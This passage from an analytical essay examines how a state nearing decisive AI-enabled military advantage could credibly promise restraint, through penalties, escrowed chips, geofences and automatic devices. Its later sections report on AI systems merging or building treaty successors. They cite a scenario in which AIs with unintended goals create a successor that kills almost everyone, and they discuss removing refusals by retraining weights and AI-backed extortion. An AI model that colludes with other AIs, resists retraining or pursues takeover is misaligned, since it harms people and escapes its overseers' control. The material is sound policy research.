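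A would make its promise while B could still hurt it, but would have to keep the promise after B no longer could. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. How a country behaves while others can constrain it may reveal little about how it would behave without constraints. A penalty that looks large now may also look trivial once AI has made the country much richer.

The type shift problem is that A's intentions may change. Standard signalling models treat a state's aims as fixed, but governments are replaced and leaders change their minds, perhaps especially when they are close to dominance. B may believe that A's current leaders are sincere and still expect their successors to attack.

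### Paying to be believed

A state can make a promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest use Kai Quek's classification of costly signals, which distinguishes them by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later actions affect that cost.

| Kind of signal | When A pays | Example | Can it restrain a stronger A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
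| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a nuclear base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds in escrow | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

A state can show resolve by spending money to mobilise troops and maintain a base, but A can't show restraint this way, because an aggressive A has even more to gain than a restrained A from avoiding an early war. An aggressive A would spend the same amount, wait until it was stronger and then attack.

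Patell and Guest show this in a formal appendix. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. After A sends its signal, B either attacks or waits. If B attacks, each side loses c. If B waits, A gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive A gains V_D from using it, and a restrained A gains nothing. If A uses it, B loses V_B, which is larger than c.

A penalty of at least V_D for using the advantage can keep the peace. Even an aggressive A then keeps its promise, so B doesn't need to know which kind of state it faces. The same condition applies to escrow.

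None of the four signals normally reveals A's intentions, because an aggressive A copies whatever a restrained A would do. The exception is an aggressive A that would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused and let B catch up. A large enough penalty or deposit makes this A refuse to send the signal. B then attacks, so the signal reveals A's intentions but doesn't prevent war. Sunk and installment costs fail even in this case, because costs high enough to deter an aggressive A from signaling would make a restrained A prefer war too.

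If a restrained A might later turn aggressive, B waits only if the chance of this is no more than c/V_B. The table below applies these conditions to the running example, which the paper does not do. A is about to become certain of victory and promises to leave B with half the prize. If A breaks the promise, B keeps only its guaranteed share. The last column assumes that the promise must last indefinitely, that B discounts the future by 5% a year, and that once A turns aggressive, it stays aggressive.

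| Occupation cost k | Penalty needed to restrain A | Highest chance of betrayal B will accept | The same as a yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | any | any |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 19% | 1.2% |
| 0 | 0.45 | 11% | 0.7% |

At k = 0.40, fighting now is worth 0.25 to B, less than the 0.45 it would keep after a betrayal, so B waits even if it expects A to break its promise. At k = 0.05, B attacks unless it expects A to keep its promise for about 80 years on average. When occupation is free, that average rises to about 150 years, and a penalty for breaking the promise would have to be worth almost half the prize.

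### Pledges and deposits

Penalties that large would be hard to arrange. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Other states can usually punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant country might not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think the damage to America's reputation would be some deterrent, though probably not enough by itself.

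A long record of keeping promises adds less to a stronger side's credibility than one might expect. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong about bargaining between AI systems, points out that when the stakes rise over time, most parties will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later.

Congress could make a pledge harder for the president to break by insisting on a say before he or she uses force, but depending on its wording, such a law might not cover machines. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. A strike by machines might meet neither condition. An occupation by robots would last longer, but might still fall outside the definition if no soldiers took part.

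An escrow deposit could in principle be as large as necessary. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep AI chips in a country over which it has little control and go on using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Once the chips were returned, the United States could attack without losing them, but no return date is needed because the chips stay useful where they are.

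Keeping the deposit large enough is a harder problem. Suppose A deposits assets worth 45% of the prize, and AI then makes the prize ten times as valuable. The deposit is now worth 4.5% of the prize, far too little to restrain A. To avoid this, deposits could grow with the economy or consist of things AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts.

A dominant A could also try to take its deposit back by force. If the host were ready to destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, A would have to strike B and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking B alone. But low occupation costs would also make the host a more tempting target, so a small neutral country might be a poor choice of host.

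### Taking conquest off the table

A could also give up the ability to conquer. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuse to do so even when the government asks. If B were certain that A had lost this ability, it wouldn't need to care about A's intentions.

B would have trouble becoming certain that A's AI systems would refuse to help A conquer. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train the refusals away. B would have to check every powerful system it knew about and rule out secret ones, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even an AI that did only harmless research could produce inventions that helped A conquer, or help build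 a successor without its restrictions.

Weapons could also have built-in restrictions. An active shield, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. But A would want a way to trigger the shield by faking an attack, and B would want a way to hide a real one. A geofence, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area, is simpler because it depends only on the weapon's location.

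Patell and Guest don't discuss occupation, but geofences may be better at hindering it than at preventing a first strike, because a garrison has to work across the border for years, while a missile only has to cross it once. If A's patrol robots shut down abroad, A could still win the war, but it would have to hold the land with soldiers until it had built unrestricted robots. Suppose that took five years and the soldiers cost 40% of the land's yield each year. With 5% discounting, k would rise from 0 to about 0.09, and B's guaranteed share would rise from 5% to 14%. Geofences could restore the old guarantee of 45% only if A could never replace the robots.

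Another proposal is a device that punishes A automatically, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres when sensors detect a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic device might leave no time for a vote, so a false alarm could be disastrous, and B would have a motive to fake one. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and they aren't sure that it should.

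### Doubt, time and B's own defences

B may not need complete reassurance. It may doubt both that A will gain a decisive advantage and that A would use one to conquer. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make restraint much more practical, because A only has to keep B's fear below the level at which B would attack.

Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would then get it, and a 70% chance that A would then use it against B. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%. That is just enough to make B attack at k = 0.05, where the limit is 19%, but not at k = 0.20. If pledges, oversight and diplomacy cut the last figure from 70% to 35%, the overall chance falls to 10.5%, and B waits even when occupation is free. None of these measures would be convincing alone, but together they might halve that last chance.

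B can also trust the promise more easily if it expects A's lead to be temporary. If B expects to catch up in five years, A has to keep the promise only until then. B can then accept a yearly chance of betrayal of about 4% at k = 0.05 and 2% when occupation is free, compared with 1.2% and 0.7% for a permanent promise. A deposit that A gets back after a fixed period could be enough to secure the promise, although a short lead can also tempt A to attack before the lead ends.

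Other states can hold deposits or impose penalties themselves. In the model, sanctions that would reduce A's payoff from conquering B by 0.45 of the prize protect B's half just as well as a deposit of that size. B has to trust those states to keep the sanctions going, which may be difficult if they depend on A for AI or trade.

B doesn't have to rely on anyone's promise if it can still hurt A after losing. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that nuclear deterrence, not AGI itself, remains the most important element of the AGI race. But if Pimpale is right about the effect of a large AI lead, a nuclear force may not protect B indefinitely.

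A country without nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy the prize. If A expected B to destroy a share D of the prize after losing, B's guarantee would rise to k_A + f_A + D. If occupation were free, B would have to be able to destroy 40% of the prize to bring its guarantee back to 45%. That may be possible with an oilfield, but probably not with farmland.

B could make the destruction automatic, so that A couldn't dismiss the threat as a bluff. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of Soviet control systems that could presumably order nuclear retaliation from sensor readings, with little human involvement. Simple machines can make a threat easy to believe, but they work badly in unexpected conditions. Unusual weather, for example, has contributed to nuclear near-launches.

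### Promises between AI systems

Some writers expect AI systems to be much better than governments at making binding agreements. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this work, but the merged company has to make sure that its managers serve its owners. Merging might suit AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to act for both. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs able to combine their goals in this way would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

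Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two ways AIs could make such a promise credible. An AI could let its rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood its commitments. Or the two could build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. If this worked, A's intentions could no longer drift from the treaty.

The rivals would still have to hand over power to the successor without either cheating. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about superhuman AI, suggests replacing both sides' systems gradually, with each side monitoring the other. If A broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight B's whole infrastructure and the 30% of its own that already obeyed the treaty. Cheating would become riskier as the replacement progressed. In the story, though, the original AIs have goals their makers didn't intend, and the successor keeps the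 peace between them but later kills almost everyone.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a related scenario, gives more attention to hardware. The successor in this scenario needs new chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. In the meantime, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and search for hidden data centres. The deal is therefore most fragile in the months before the successor takes over.

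Both methods also assume that one AI can tell what another will do. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares reading another AI's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Current systems don't have a list of goals that a rival could read. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that several AIs could jointly build a much more capable one to judge whether each of them was sincere, but that even a large advantage in ability probably wouldn't be enough. For example, people can't predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, even though human brains are far larger.

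Clifton adds that AIs may become able to start a destructive conflict before they can build transparent successors. They might also delay building them because a rival would gain ground in the meantime. In either case, the technology for keeping promises could arrive after the power shift that made it necessary.

States face a further difficulty. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that an AI that people can shut down or change can hardly merge with one that they can't. Similarly, if A's government can retrain its AI, the AI's promise is no more credible than the government's. If the government can't retrain it, the promise may hold, but the government has given up control of its own army. Few governments would accept that to reassure a weaker rival.

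*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes more modest tools, such as escrow payments and contracts designed for AI agents, some of which could connect agents to existing human arrangements. These may work well in commerce, where a court can enforce the terms, but there is no such court between A and B.

Better commitment could even leave B worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments can also support extortion and brinkmanship. B is guaranteed a share only because A can't credibly threaten a war that would leave A worse off. If A could bind its AI to attack unless B surrendered everything, B's best response would be to surrender, even at k = 0.40.

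*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a reason to think such threats would be harder to make than promises. Verifying a complex commitment takes effort from both sides, and B has little reason to help A prove a threat is serious. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because B can understand them without A's help.

B could also bind itself first, by committing to fight rather than accept less than 45%. But if each side binds itself without knowing what the other has done, they may go to war even though both know the odds and the costs. Clifton suggests that AIs could agree in advance that if their commitments clash, they will bargain again before anyone attacks.
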